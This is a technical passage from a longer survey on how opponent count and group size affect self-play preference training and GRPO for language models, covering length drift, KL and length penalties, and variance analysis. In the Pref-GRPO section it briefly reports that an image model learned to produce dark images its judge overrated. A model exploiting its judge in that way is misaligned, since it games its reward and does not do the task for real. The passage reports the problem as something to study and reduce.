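Growth after the first round gives stronger evidence, because subtracting the first-round length removes any constant difference due to generation settings. From the first round to the third, answers in all three K = 5 series grew by 249 to 308 characters, while the K = 2 answers grew by 13. Tang and colleagues continued their run for nine rounds, and its answers grew by at least 170 characters over every pair of successive rounds.

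Chance differences between runs could therefore explain the final gap of 202 characters, but they don't easily explain why growth almost stopped at K = 2. One run can't settle the question. The released models may come from the same training run as the published figures, in which case the table contains only two independent K = 5 runs. Growth also depends on the starting model. With K = 5, Llama's answers grew by only 104 characters after the first round.

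### Why K might affect length

Both runs trained on the best and worst of five responses, so K affected only the size and noise of the targets and how the training signal was divided between the winner and the loser.

Targets are smaller at K = 2 than at K = 5, by up to 37.5 per cent when verdicts are hard. First-round answers were 93 characters longer at K = 2, but they should have been shorter if smaller targets slowed the whole process. This is not strong evidence against that explanation, because first-round lengths at K = 5 range from 1,802 to 2,028 characters.

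S-SPPO provides a better test, since it also trains on the best and worst of five but shrinks the targets according to how similar the pair is. At a similarity of 0.5 it halves them, which is a larger reduction than going from K = 5 to K = 2. Its answers were still no shorter than SPPO's when the same team measured both. The test is imperfect because S-SPPO also adds a term to the loss and reduces some targets much more than others. If pairs that differ greatly in length also tend to differ in meaning, their targets stay relatively large, and the pressure towards longer answers could remain.

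Extra noise is unlikely to hide the judge's preference for length, because random errors largely cancel over the roughly 20,000 winners in a round, but a steady preference does not. Noise could still slow learning, because optimizers such as Adam take smaller steps in a consistent direction when gradients vary more. However, the K = 2 estimates in this experiment were only slightly noisier, and slower learning would also have affected the first round.

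The third difference is which responses receive the largest targets. Suppose one long response beats each of four short ones with probability 0.95, and the short ones tie with each other. At η = 1,000, the targets are as follows.

| | Long winner | Short loser |
|---|---|---|
| K = 5 | +360 | −90 |
| K = 2 | +225 | −225 |

The gap between the two targets is 450 in both cases. With K = 5, training mainly raises the probability of the unusual long response. With K = 2, it raises that probability less and lowers the probability of an ordinary short response more. The probability removed from the short response can shift to other short responses as well as to long ones, so length might grow less with K = 2.

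The opposite happens when four long responses are equally good and the fifth is short and poor. K = 5 then puts most of the weight on lowering the short response, while K = 2 puts more on raising a long one. The overall effect depends on which pattern is more common, and Wu and colleagues report no response lengths from their training data. Researchers could estimate the overall effect without training another model by calculating the targets at both values of K for the same first-round responses and comparing how strongly they favour longer responses.

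This effect should also be present from the first round, so, like the smaller targets, it does not easily explain the 93-character difference. None of the three explanations has direct support. Repeated K = 2 runs would show whether growth really stops, and the target calculation would show whether the division between winners and losers could be the reason.

### The number of candidates

Output length could depend more on how many responses developers choose from than on how many opponents they use to estimate a win probability. When developers keep the best and worst responses from a larger group, the two differ more in the judge's score. If the score also rises with length, they differ more in length too.

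If scores and lengths follow a joint normal distribution, the expected difference in length between the best and worst response is

r × σ × d

where r is the correlation between score and length, σ is the standard deviation of length among responses to the same prompt, and d is the expected gap between the highest and lowest score in standard deviations. For two, five and eight responses, d is 1.13, 2.33 and 2.85. With a correlation of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 400 characters, both chosen for illustration, the winner would be longer than the loser by about 90, 186 and 228 characters on average.

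A developer who samples two responses instead of five would therefore roughly halve the average difference in length within each training pair. Sampling eight instead of five would increase it by 22 per cent. The K = 2 run does not test this effect because its pairs also came from five candidates.

*DCRM* (2025) compares five candidates with eight, but it looks for a pair whose difference in reward is large relative to how much the two responses differ, rather than taking the best and worst responses. Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers averaged 1,502 characters before training, 1,561 after training with five candidates and 1,548 with eight. The 13-character difference is far smaller than the differences between SPPO runs, so it doesn't suggest that a larger group makes answers longer.

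That result doesn't contradict the calculation, because a rule that penalizes large differences between responses could also avoid pairs with very different lengths. The experiment also built one new dataset for each group size and did not follow the model through successive rounds. Selecting from eight candidates raised the length-controlled win rate from 22.41 to 23.35 and the raw rate from 17.20 to 17.89. *DCRM* describes these gains as diminishing returns and suggests that responses from a single model may offer only limited variety.

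### Penalties for leaving the starting model

Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model seems an obvious way to limit drift, since that model writes shorter answers. In Tang and colleagues' method, regularized self-play, the loss becomes

SPPO loss + λ × distance from the starting model

where λ controls the strength of the penalty. The result depends on how the distance is defined. The reverse KL divergence averages over the trained policy's responses and penalizes those that the starting model would rarely give. The forward KL divergence averages over the starting model's responses and penalizes a policy that has become unlikely to give them.

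A reverse KL penalty can allow a policy to give only long answers. If the policy gives only the longest tenth of the starting model's responses, in their original proportions, the reverse KL divergence is log 10, or about 2.3, because each of these responses is ten times as probable as before. The forward KL divergence is infinite because the policy never gives the other nine-tenths. A forward penalty should therefore do more to preserve short answers.

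Tang and colleagues tested both penalties with PairRM and K = 5. In the table, the numbers after "forward" and "reverse" are the values of λ, and the win rates are length-controlled.

| Model and penalty | Length, round 1 | Length, round 2 | Length, round 3 | Win rate, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, forward 0.1 and reverse 0.5 | 1,763 | 1,992 | 2,286 | 35.44 |
| Mistral, forward 0.01 and reverse 0.5 | 1,793 | 2,006 | 2,411 | 32.24 |
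| Llama-3-8B, no penalty | 1,962 | 2,021 | 2,066 | 38.77 |
| Llama-3-8B, forward 0.1 | 1,920 | 1,973 | 1,948 | 36.64 |
| Llama-3-8B, reverse 0.5 | 2,100 | 2,289 | 2,504 | 43.66 |
| Llama-3-8B, forward and reverse | 2,100 | 2,308 | 2,465 | 41.84 |
| Gemma-2-2B, no penalty | 2,191 | 2,372 | 2,471 | 50.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B, reverse 0.1 | 2,213 | 2,337 | 2,443 | 51.83 |

The forward penalty shortened answers on both models. On Llama, it cut the final length by 118 characters and lowered the length-controlled win rate by 2.13 points. On Mistral, where Tang and colleagues combined the two penalties, raising the forward λ from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the final length by 125 characters, and the length-controlled win rate rose by 3.20 points. The forward penalty can therefore come with a lower or higher win rate, depending on the model and what developers combine it with.

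By contrast, Llama's final answers were 438 characters longer with the reverse penalty than without it. Gemma's were 28 characters shorter, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Tang and colleagues found that a stronger reverse penalty also lengthened Mistral's answers. After three rounds, their best Mistral model's answers were 235 characters longer than those of their own unpenalized SPPO model. Using the reverse penalty to keep a model close to its starting point therefore does not keep answers short, which also makes the smaller targets at K = 2 a less likely explanation for the shorter answers.

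The size of the effect on Llama is uncertain because the unpenalized figures come from Wu and colleagues. In the estimate that Tang and colleagues use, the reverse penalty is the squared difference between a response's log-probabilities under the two models. The models are identical when the first round starts, so the penalty has no gradient and should initially change training very little. Yet after that round, the penalized model's answers were 138 characters longer than the unpenalized model's. Some of this difference may come from the two teams' set-ups or from chance. The comparison between penalties is more reliable because Tang and colleagues trained both models. The final answers of the model trained with the reverse penalty were 556 characters longer than those of the model trained with the forward penalty.

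### Length penalties and earlier stopping

Developers can also penalize length directly. With a judge such as PairRM, the simplest way is to subtract a fixed amount per extra character from the score difference before converting it into a probability. Suppose the first response is 300 characters longer and scores 1.0 higher, which gives it a win probability of 0.73 without a penalty. A penalty of 0.001 per character reduces the difference to 0.7 and the win probability to 0.67. Because the penalty is applied before selection, it can change which responses enter the training data.

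In DPO, developers can leave the judge's choice alone and change the loss. DPO passes the gap between the winner's and loser's log-ratios, scaled by β, through the logistic function. A length-penalized version adds a term to that gap:

α × (winner's length − loser's length)

The added term accounts for part of the win when the winner is longer, so training raises that response's probability less strongly, and it does the opposite when the winner is shorter. At the start of a round, every pair normally has a gradient weight of 0.5. An added term of 1 lowers the weight to 0.27, and a term of −1 raises it to 0.73.

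The strength of the penalty is hard to choose. A weak penalty leaves most of the bias in place, while a strong one rewards answers for leaving out things that people want. Repeated rounds make the choice harder, because the right value for the starting model may be too small once answers have grown longer and differ more in length. Neither Wu and colleagues' DPO runs nor Snorkel's model uses an explicit length penalty, so the comparison on Mistral can't show how much a penalty would reduce drift or what drawbacks it would have.

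SimPO, another preference-training method, reduces length bias by using the average log-probability per token instead of the sum. With a sum, tiny changes to each token can add up to a large change in the log-probability of a long response. Tang and colleagues list a SimPO model trained from the same Mistral model, with an average length of 2,193 characters and a length-controlled win rate of 32.1 per cent. Its answers are slightly longer than those of SPPO at K = 5, but it scores 3.57 points higher. SimPO trains on a fixed set of responses, so this result doesn't show how length would change if each round used new ones.

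Stopping earlier requires no change to the loss. In Tang and colleagues' nine-round SPPO run, answers grew from 2,051 characters after the third round to 3,402 after the ninth, while the length-controlled win rate fell from 29.17 to 24.47. The raw win rate peaked at 30.99 after the sixth round. A developer who tracked only the raw rate would have stopped there, with answers 384 characters longer and a length-controlled rate 1.14 points lower than after the third round.

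The choice of measure also matters within a round, because *S-SPPO* carries forward the checkpoint with the highest PairRM win rate on prompts held out from training. If PairRM favours longer answers, this selection can add to the drift towards longer outputs even when the checkpoints are otherwise equally good. A length-controlled measure would reduce this effect, provided its correction works at the lengths involved.

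### What shorter answers cost

The K = 2 model, which gave shorter answers, finished with win rates 0.27 points (length-controlled) and 2.80 points (raw) below those of Wu and colleagues' K = 5 run. It finished 0.91 and 1.53 points below Tang and colleagues' K = 5 run, with answers 90 characters shorter. The two K = 5 runs differed from each other by 0.64 and 1.27 points. Sampling only two candidates could lower win rates more, because the responses in each pair would differ less in quality as well as in length.

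## Game-based training with one opponent sample or eight

SPPO is one of several methods that aim at the equilibrium of the preference game. Some of the others compare each response with one opponent, and some with several. None of them compares a response with itself, so K in this section excludes the self-comparison. One opponent is enough to make the training signal correct on average if the method uses the verdict unchanged. If the method first passes the estimate through a nonlinear function, a small K makes the signal wrong on average as well as noisy.

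### Nash-MD and the single comparison

Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD (the letters stand for mirror descent), in which the policy plays against a mixture of itself and the starting model. To form the mixture, the method raises each model's probability for a response to a power, multiplies the two and rescales the results to add up to 1. If π′ is the mixture, the exact update resembles SPPO's:

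π_{t+1}(y) = π′(y) × e^(η P(y ≻ π′)) / Z_t

Because the starting model is part of the mixture, every update pulls the policy back towards it. The target is therefore the equilibrium of a slightly different game, which penalises each player, with strength τ, for moving away from the starting model. With exact win probabilities and shrinking steps, the KL divergence between that equilibrium and the policy after T updates is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound applies to the last policy, whereas SPPO's theorem applies only to an average over all rounds.

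For language models, Munos and colleagues replace the exact update with a gradient that needs one response y from the policy and one opponent y′ from the mixture:

(P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − τ log(π(y)/μ(y))) × gradient of log π(y)

Here μ is the starting model. The opponent appears only in P(y ≻ y′), whose average over opponents drawn from π′ is P(y ≻ π′), so a single opponent gives the right gradient on average. A hard verdict of 1 or 0 can replace the probability because its average is that probability. Subtracting 1/2 leaves the expected gradient unchanged but makes the estimate less noisy. If half the verdicts are wins, the average square of the verdict term falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

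The noise is still large. If y has a win probability of 0.7 against the mixture, the multiplier should be 0.2, ignoring the penalty. One hard verdict makes it either +0.5 or −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.46, and the sign is wrong 30 per cent of the time. Averaging over eight opponents cuts the standard deviation to 0.16. The sign is then wrong 6 per cent of the time, and the multiplier is zero another 14 per cent of the time.

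Training can succeed despite this noise. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize text and used a much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, to compare the summaries. A model trained against a mixture of itself and the starting model, with a weight of 0.125 on the starting model, beat the starting model 98.2 per cent of the time and a pure self-play model 59.2 per cent of the time. A model trained only against the starting model beat the self-play model 21.1 per cent of the time. The choice of opponent policy made a large difference, although the researchers did not tune each method separately.

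### When extra opponents are worth their cost

Eight opponents give a better gradient for each response, but developers could use the same computation to train on more responses. With one opponent, each trained response requires two generated responses, and with eight it requires nine. Let V_r be the variance that comes from the choice of prompt and response, and V_o the variance that comes from one opponent and its verdict. For a budget of N generated responses, the variance of the average gradient is

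(K + 1)(V_r + V_o/K) / N

Using eight opponents is better than using one only if V_o is more than eight times V_r. With hard verdicts, no penalty and gradients of log π that are similar in size, this holds when the responses' true win probabilities are typically within about 0.17 of 1/2. If the responses have a strict ranking, the typical distance from 1/2 is 0.29, so it is better to use one opponent and more responses. If the responses are almost equally good, most of the variation in the verdicts is noise, and eight opponents are better.

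This calculation leaves out the compute needed to run the judge and to train on each response. It also assumes that each opponent is used only once. In self-play, the responses to a prompt can be one another's opponents, as in SPPO, and a larger K then takes far less compute.

### Win rates as rewards

SPO shares its full name, Self-Play Preference Optimization, with SPPO but is a different method. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPO for agents that act over many steps and tests it on simulated control tasks. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one attempt at a task. SPO scores a trajectory by the proportion of the policy's other recent trajectories that it beats, so one that beats six out of eight scores 0.75. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then uses this score as its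 reward, whereas SPPO turns such a score into a target for a log-probability.

Recent trajectories are convenient opponents because the agent has already produced them. They come from slightly earlier policies, though, so going further back for more opponents reduces sampling error but makes the estimate more outdated.

Swamy and colleagues prove that the average policy over T updates approaches the equilibrium, with an error of at most 2 × regret / T. Regret is the total payoff the algorithm lost compared with the best fixed policy in hindsight. If regret grows in proportion to √T, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The main proof assumes exact preferences, but an extension covers algorithms that receive only the preference between one pair of policies at each update.

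In one test, the researchers randomly flipped some of the preferences. SPO still learned about as well as methods that train a reward model, even though it has no such model to average out mistakes over many similar trajectories. This suggests that reinforcement learning alone can average out much of the noise, at least on control tasks. *REBEL* (2024) adapts the approach to language models. It samples at least two responses per prompt, fits differences in log-ratios to differences in win rate by least squares, and allows single hard verdicts in place of exact probabilities.

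### Direct Nash Optimization in theory and practice

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, use a different loss. In each round, their method (DNO) computes the win probabilities r₁ and r₂ of two responses against the current policy. It then gives the pair a soft label:

label = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ is the logistic function. The model learns to match this label with the scaled gap between its two log-ratios, as in DPO, except that DPO's label is always 1.

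They prove a bound on how far the trained policy ends up from the exact update in a given round:

average squared distance ≤ constant × C × R² × log(|Π|/δ) / N

The distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses. C is large when the training pairs poorly cover the responses that the two policies would give. R limits the size of the rewards, |Π| is the number of policies that training could produce, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. N is the number of training examples, and quadrupling N halves the bound on the typical distance.

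The bound does not contain K because it treats the win probabilities as exact. It covers the error from fitting a correct target with limited data, but not the error in a target estimated from a few opponent samples. It also assumes that the exact update is one of the policies that training could produce.

Sampling error would add little bias to the soft labels themselves. If the two responses have win probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the exact label is 0.599. With one independent hard verdict for each response, the label averages 0.592, because the logistic function is almost straight over this small range. The bias grows if developers multiply the win probabilities by a large constant, which Rosset and colleagues discuss as a way to bring the labels close to 0 or 1. With a constant of 10, the exact label is 0.98, but the average label is 0.70 at K = 1 and 0.91 at K = 8.

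The practical version of DNO avoids this calculation by dropping the soft label. It samples five responses per prompt and adds an answer from GPT-4-Turbo. As written, the algorithm ranks these six answers by their share of wins, using one sampled verdict per comparison. In the experiments, GPT-4-Turbo instead read the answers side by side and scored each on a six-point scale. A winner needed a score of 5 or 6, and the loser had to score at least two points lower, or one point lower if the winner came from the policy. The selected pairs went into a DPO-type loss with a label of 1. The scores therefore determine which pairs enter training but don't affect the size of the targets.

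Including GPT-4-Turbo's answer also changes what the win shares estimate. A response that wins with probability 0.7 against the policy and 0.2 against GPT-4-Turbo would average 0.6 over its five opponents.

Requiring a wide margin removes near-ties, where noise is most likely to produce the wrong winner. Rosset and colleagues tested such a filter with ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset. Training on the 42,000 pairs with a clear margin gave a raw AlpacaEval win rate of 11.60 per cent, compared with 9.60 per cent for all 63,000 pairs. With 805 instructions, a two-point gap could be chance, but removing a third of the data did no visible harm.

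Three rounds of the full method raised the raw win rate of a 7-billion-parameter model from 6.99 to 24.97 per cent, and its average answer grew from 1,174 to 2,228 characters. The responses sampled for training averaged 162 words at the start, 671 after one round and 361 after two. Rosset and colleagues regard the spike after the first round as computation wasted on a spurious signal. They suspect that the number of rounds matters more than the number of samples in each round, but did not test this thoroughly.

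They also prove that the exact update always produces a policy that beats the previous one. But when preferences are circular, as in the earlier example of A, B and C, a series of such wins may not add up to progress.

### Convergence with noisy win probabilities

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, include errors in the win probabilities in their proof. An extragradient method takes a trial step, estimates win probabilities against the trial policy, then returns to where it started and takes the real step using those estimates. Looking ahead in this way counteracts the circling that intransitive preferences can cause. Each step has the form

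new logits = (1 − ηβ) × old logits + ηβ × (starting model's logits + estimated win probabilities/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the starting model, and every possible response has its own logit. If the errors average zero and are independent across responses, the expected KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T updates is at most

(1 − ηβ)^T × initial divergence + 4σ² log(3M)/β

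where M is the number of possible responses and σ² limits the variance of the errors. The first term shrinks towards zero with more updates, but the second does not. Averaging over K independent opponents divides σ² by K, so eight opponents reduce the second term to an eighth of its size.

The bound is loose, even for a game with three responses. A hard verdict has σ² = 1/4, so with β = 1 the second term is 2.2 at K = 1 and 0.27 at K = 8. By comparison, in the circular example, a policy that gives A half the time and B and C a quarter each has a divergence of 0.06 from the equal mixture. The theorem is even harder to apply to a language model, because it requires η to be less than about 1/(2M), and M exceeds 10^45 for strings of ten tokens. Its independence assumption also fails when responses share opponents. The theorem is more useful for understanding how the remaining error depends on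 noise than for choosing K.

The version of EGPO for neural networks fits the difference between the log-ratios of two responses, y and y′, to the difference between their verdicts against one shared opponent, y″. Zhou, Fazel and Du prove that this also gives the right gradient on average. When the judge returns probabilities, sharing the opponent can cancel most of the noise from sampling it, because its strength affects both responses. If a strong opponent lowers the first response's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.5 and the second's from 0.4 to 0.2, the difference is still 0.3. Sharing the opponent does not remove the noise from hard verdicts, or any effect that depends on how a particular opponent matches up with each response.

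In their experiment, a fine-tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters served as both the training judge and the final evaluator. They trained another Gemma model of the same size on safety prompts for ten epochs. The best EGPO checkpoint beat the starting model 77.4 per cent of the time, compared with 72.9 per cent for Nash-MD with a similar regression loss. These results compare algorithms with the same judge, so they don't isolate the effect of K.

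### Risk-sensitive games

A win probability is an average, and two policies with the same average can fail in very different ways. A policy that wins with probability 0.7 on every prompt has the same overall win rate as one that wins with probability 0.8 on seven-eighths of the prompts and always loses on the rest. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, replace the average with a risk measure, which gives more weight to bad outcomes. One example is the entropic risk measure. For win probabilities X against different opponents, it can be written as the score

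−(1/a) × log(average of e^(−aX))

A larger a puts more weight on the opponents that are hardest to beat.

This is a curved function of an average, so a small K biases it. Suppose a response beats nine-tenths of its opponents with probability 0.9 and the remaining tenth with probability 0.1. Its average win probability is 0.82 and, with a = 5, its exact risk-adjusted score is 0.53. With a single opponent, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, so the estimate is just X, which averages 0.82 and includes no adjustment for risk. At K = 8 the estimate averages 0.64, still well above the exact score.

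Horwitz and colleagues work out how these errors affect training. When the game has a penalty strong enough to give it a single stable equilibrium, their bound on the squared distance from that equilibrium has three terms. The first comes from the starting error and shrinks with every update. The other two remain. The bias adds a term of order 1/K, however small the steps are, and the variance adds a term of order η/K, where η is the step size.

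Estimates of an ordinary win probability have variance but no bias, so developers can reduce η instead of raising K. Using one opponent and steps an eighth as large gives about the same noise term as using eight opponents and full-sized steps, but it takes about eight times as many updates. For a risk measure, smaller steps cannot replace extra opponents because they do not reduce the bias.

An alternative is to estimate the bias and subtract it. Horwitz and colleagues use the opponents they have already sampled to keep a running estimate, which they update faster than the policy. For smooth risk measures such as the entropic one, this reduces the remaining bias from order 1/K to order 1/K². In a simulated game with 15 opponents per estimate, the correction reduced the final squared error from about 10⁻⁴ to about 2 × 10⁻⁶. With 130 opponents, the corrected and uncorrected methods performed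 almost equally well.

Raising K makes the estimate of the average more precise, but it cannot replace a risk measure because it gives no extra weight to the prompts or opponents on which the model does badly. In experiments with language models, Horwitz and colleagues found that training with risk measures caused no statistically significant drop in preference win rate compared with ordinary training. Safety results improved consistently, including on held-out categories of harm.

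### Is sampling noise what limits win-rate training?

Win-rate training has a theoretical advantage over DPO. Its objective is itself a win rate, so any improvement in the objective improves the model's win rate, whereas a lower DPO loss can accompany a lower win rate. The difficulty of optimizing the objective offsets this advantage, because in practice training may not achieve that improvement. Zhang and Ranganath blame this difficulty for the disappointing results of win-rate training.

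Sampling noise could be part of this difficulty, because the gradient for a win rate depends on a few sampled responses and their verdicts. But optimization can also fail for reasons that extra opponents wouldn't fix. For example, if the policy almost never produces a good response, comparing its usual responses with eight opponents instead of one won't help it find a better one. Zhang and Ranganath recommend running these methods with several random seeds, which makes sense if results vary by chance, but that variation could come from the opponents, the trained responses or the order of the prompts. Their finding that optimization success predicts performance therefore doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from sampling noise.

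The experiment by Zhou, Fazel and Du suggests that the form of the update can matter substantially. The policy-gradient version of Nash-MD reached a win rate of only 55.2 per cent against the starting model, almost 18 points below the version with a regression loss. Both formulas need just one opponent sample, so a difference in K is unlikely to explain the gap. The same noise may affect the two losses' updates differently. The implementations also differed, as the policy-gradient version came from the TRL library and the researchers wrote the other themselves.

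Zhang and Ranganath also mention that developers can avoid sampling opponents during policy training by training a separate model to predict a response's average win probability against a fixed policy. Because this model learns from many prompts, it can average out much of the noise in individual comparisons. However, any systematic mistakes it makes would act like judge error, and in self-play developers would have to keep retraining it as the opponent changed.

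## Group size in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often uses a separate model to predict average outcomes, which takes considerable memory and compute. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does not need this model because it samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Developers must choose the group size, G, much as they choose K in SPPO. GRPO usually uses the group only to calculate that average, so a small group is less of a problem than in SPPO, which uses the group to estimate the win probability itself.

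### A baseline from the group

The reward is either a judge's score for a single response or, when a program checks the answers, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Policy-gradient methods subtract a baseline from the reward and multiply the gradient of the response's log-probability by the difference, called the advantage. Responses with a positive advantage become more probable. A baseline that doesn't depend on the response, like the 1/2 that Nash-MD subtracts, affects only the noise in the gradient.

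Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, gets its baseline from a second network called a critic. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes GRPO as a variant of PPO that replaces the critic with group scores, and traces it to DeepSeekMath, the company DeepSeek's work on mathematical reasoning. The advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

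where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Leave-one-out methods subtract the average of the other G − 1 rewards from each reward and don't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO includes the response's own reward in the average, which multiplies the reward's distance from the baseline by (G − 1)/G, just as the self-comparison does in SPPO. In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation cancels this factor.

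### Groups of two and five

Suppose a judge gives five responses the following rewards.

| Reward | Leave-one-out advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +0.50 | +1.38 |
| 0.6 | +0.13 | +0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.0 | −0.63 | −1.73 |

If the differences between the five rewards were all ten times smaller, the leave-one-out advantages would also be ten times smaller, but the GRPO advantages would stay the same because they depend only on the rewards' relative spacing.

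With two responses, GRPO advantages preserve only which reward is higher. The standard deviation is half the difference between the rewards, so the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the rewards are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.50. Leave-one-out advantages would be ±0.8 in the first case and ±0.01 in the second. Only a difference about as small as ε would noticeably reduce the GRPO advantages.

Averaging over many groups of two recovers some information about how much better or worse a response is, but not how large the differences in score were. If a response has a win probability p against the policy and there are no ties, its advantage in a group of two is +1 with probability p and −1 otherwise. Its average advantage is 2(p − 1/2), which is proportional to SPPO's target. GRPO with groups of two therefore trains on win probabilities even when the judge supplies scores. Each response has only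 one opponent, so the signal is as noisy as Nash-MD's with a single hard verdict.

When a program marks answers right or wrong, a group of two gives advantages of ±1 if exactly one answer is correct and 0 if both get the same mark. In a group of five with one correct answer, that answer gets +2 and the others get −0.5 each. If four are correct, each of them gets +0.5 and the wrong one gets −2.

### More prompts or larger groups

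A fixed budget of N responses covers N/G prompts. Small groups cover more prompts, but their baselines are noisier. Let V_w be the gradient variance among responses to the same prompt when the baseline is exact, and V_p the variance of the average gradient from one prompt to another. If rewards and gradients are only weakly related, the variance of the overall gradient with leave-one-out advantages is about

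(G × V_p + (G/(G − 1)) × V_w) / N

For a given number of responses, the variance is lowest when G = 1 + √(V_w/V_p). The best group size is two if V_w and V_p are equal, five if V_w is 16 times V_p, and sixteen if it is 225 times V_p. Even if V_p were zero, groups of two would give less than twice the variance of groups of sixteen for the same number of responses.

With right-or-wrong rewards, a group in which every answer gets the same mark has no effect on the model. The table shows how often a group contains both correct and wrong answers.

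| Chance that one answer is correct | G = 2 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 10% | 18% | 57% | 81% |
| 30% | 42% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises that groups of two work best when the model answers 30 to 70 per cent of attempts correctly, and that harder prompts need larger groups. But when the total number of responses is fixed, group size has little effect on the chance of getting both correct and incorrect answers within a group on hard prompts. At a 10 per cent success rate, eight groups of two have an 80 per cent chance of producing at least one such group, compared with 81 per cent for one group of sixteen. At 1 per cent, both have a 15 per cent chance. The model is more likely to learn from a particular hard prompt if the group is larger, but it doesn't find correct answers more often.

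Developers can also vary the group size from question to question. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) proposes allocating responses adaptively. If every question gets eight responses, for example, all eight may fail on a hard question, while an easy question gets more than it needs.

The best group size depended on the compute budget in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), which trained 7-billion-parameter models with groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32 responses. For the same number of different prompts, groups of 32 gave the lowest test loss, but that run also generated eight times as many responses as the run with groups of 4. When compute was held equal, smaller groups did better on low budgets and larger groups on high ones.

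*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) tried groups of 2, 4 and 8 responses on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that the training objective fluctuated less as groups grew. DeepSeekMath had used groups of 64. The 2025 paper suggests that a stronger penalty for diverging from the starting model can offset the noise of small groups, although too strong a penalty prevents useful exploration.

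A smoother objective doesn't guarantee a better policy. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) tested group sizes from 8 to 128 in classical reinforcement learning environments, where an agent acts over many steps instead of writing text. Groups of eight generally did best. Larger groups allow fewer updates from the same amount of experience. In these environments, the states an agent happened to visit may also have affected its rewards more than the quality of its policy did. Responses to a single prompt give a fairer comparison because they all start from the same text.

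### Two responses against sixteen

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), a different team from SPPO's, ran the most direct test of groups of two in *It Takes Two*. They trained several language models on reasoning tasks with right-or-wrong rewards. Models trained with groups of two reached 98.1 per cent of the performance of those trained with groups of sixteen, using 12.5 per cent of the responses and 21 per cent of the training time.

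Since 12.5 per cent is exactly 2/16, the two settings trained on the same number of groups. The smaller groups did almost as well with an eighth of the responses, which is a harder test than splitting the same number of responses into groups of different sizes. Training time fell by a smaller proportion than the number of responses, which would happen if about a tenth of the original time didn't depend on how many responses the model generated.

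Groups of two can keep 98.1 per cent of the final score while keeping a smaller share of the improvement from training. If the starting model scored 40 and groups of sixteen raised its score to 50, groups of two would raise it to about 49, a gain about 90 per cent as large.

Wu, Ma and colleagues explain the result by rewriting the GRPO gradient. If p̂ is the proportion of correct answers in a group, and we ignore the limits that GRPO places on large changes in probability, the gradient is

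√(p̂(1 − p̂)) × (average gradient of correct answers − average gradient of wrong answers)

DPO's gradient is also a positive weight times the difference between the gradients for the winning and losing responses. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) proves the same correspondence for right-or-wrong rewards. On this view, the group provides contrasts between good and bad answers, and extra responses only make each contrast less noisy.

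The subtraction can reduce noise when the gradients of correct and wrong answers share a component, because that component cancels. If the two gradients have equal variance, subtracting one in full from the other reduces the variance only when their correlation is above 0.5. Responses to the same prompt share its topic and often its format, so some correlation is likely, but it may not exceed 0.5.

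Group size also affects how much each prompt counts. Wu, Ma and colleagues show that in groups of two, the average advantage is 1 − p for a correct answer and −p for a wrong one, where p is the true success rate. In very large groups, these values are divided by √(p(1 − p)), which gives relatively more weight to very hard and very easy prompts. With groups of two, a prompt with a 10 per cent success rate gets on average 0.36 times the weight of one with a 50 per cent rate. With groups of sixteen, the ratio is about 0.53. Small groups therefore shift training towards prompts of medium difficulty as well as adding noise.

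*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* provides some contrary evidence, since its larger groups did better when compute was plentiful. Its smallest group has four responses, though, so it isn't a direct rebuttal. Both results could hold if a short run gains most from seeing many prompts and a long run eventually needs gradients with less noise.

### Win rates as rewards

When a judge compares pairs of responses, developers can use each response's share of wins within its group as the reward. These shares average 1/2 if the judge is consistent, so the group baseline is known in advance. Including each response's comparison with itself does not change GRPO's advantages.

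*Pref-GRPO* (2025) applies this idea to models that generate images from text. When researchers trained a model to maximize scores from a judge called UnifiedReward, the model learned to produce dark images that the judge overrated. Converting the same scores into win rates within each group greatly reduced this problem and gave consistently better results, and a judge built to compare pairs did even better.

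Win rates limit the effect of an unusual score. If five images have a strict ranking, their GRPO advantages are always +1.41, +0.71, 0, −0.71 and −1.41, however far ahead the winner's score is. In a group of two, scores and win rates both give advantages of ±1, so converting scores to win rates can help only in groups of three or more. The gain in *Pref-GRPO* is therefore not evidence that the method would work equally well with pairs.

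A pairwise judge also needs more comparisons per response as groups get larger. Sixteen responses take 8 comparisons in groups of two, 56 in groups of eight and 120 in a single group of sixteen, and running each pair in both orders doubles these counts. A judge that scores one response at a time needs 16 calls whatever the group size.

A knockout tournament among eight responses would take seven comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, and the number of matches won can serve as the reward. These rewards are coarse, since half the responses get zero, and they depend on the draw. Even if the judge always picks the better response, the second-best has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best in the first match and getting the same reward as the worst.

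### Five games or one

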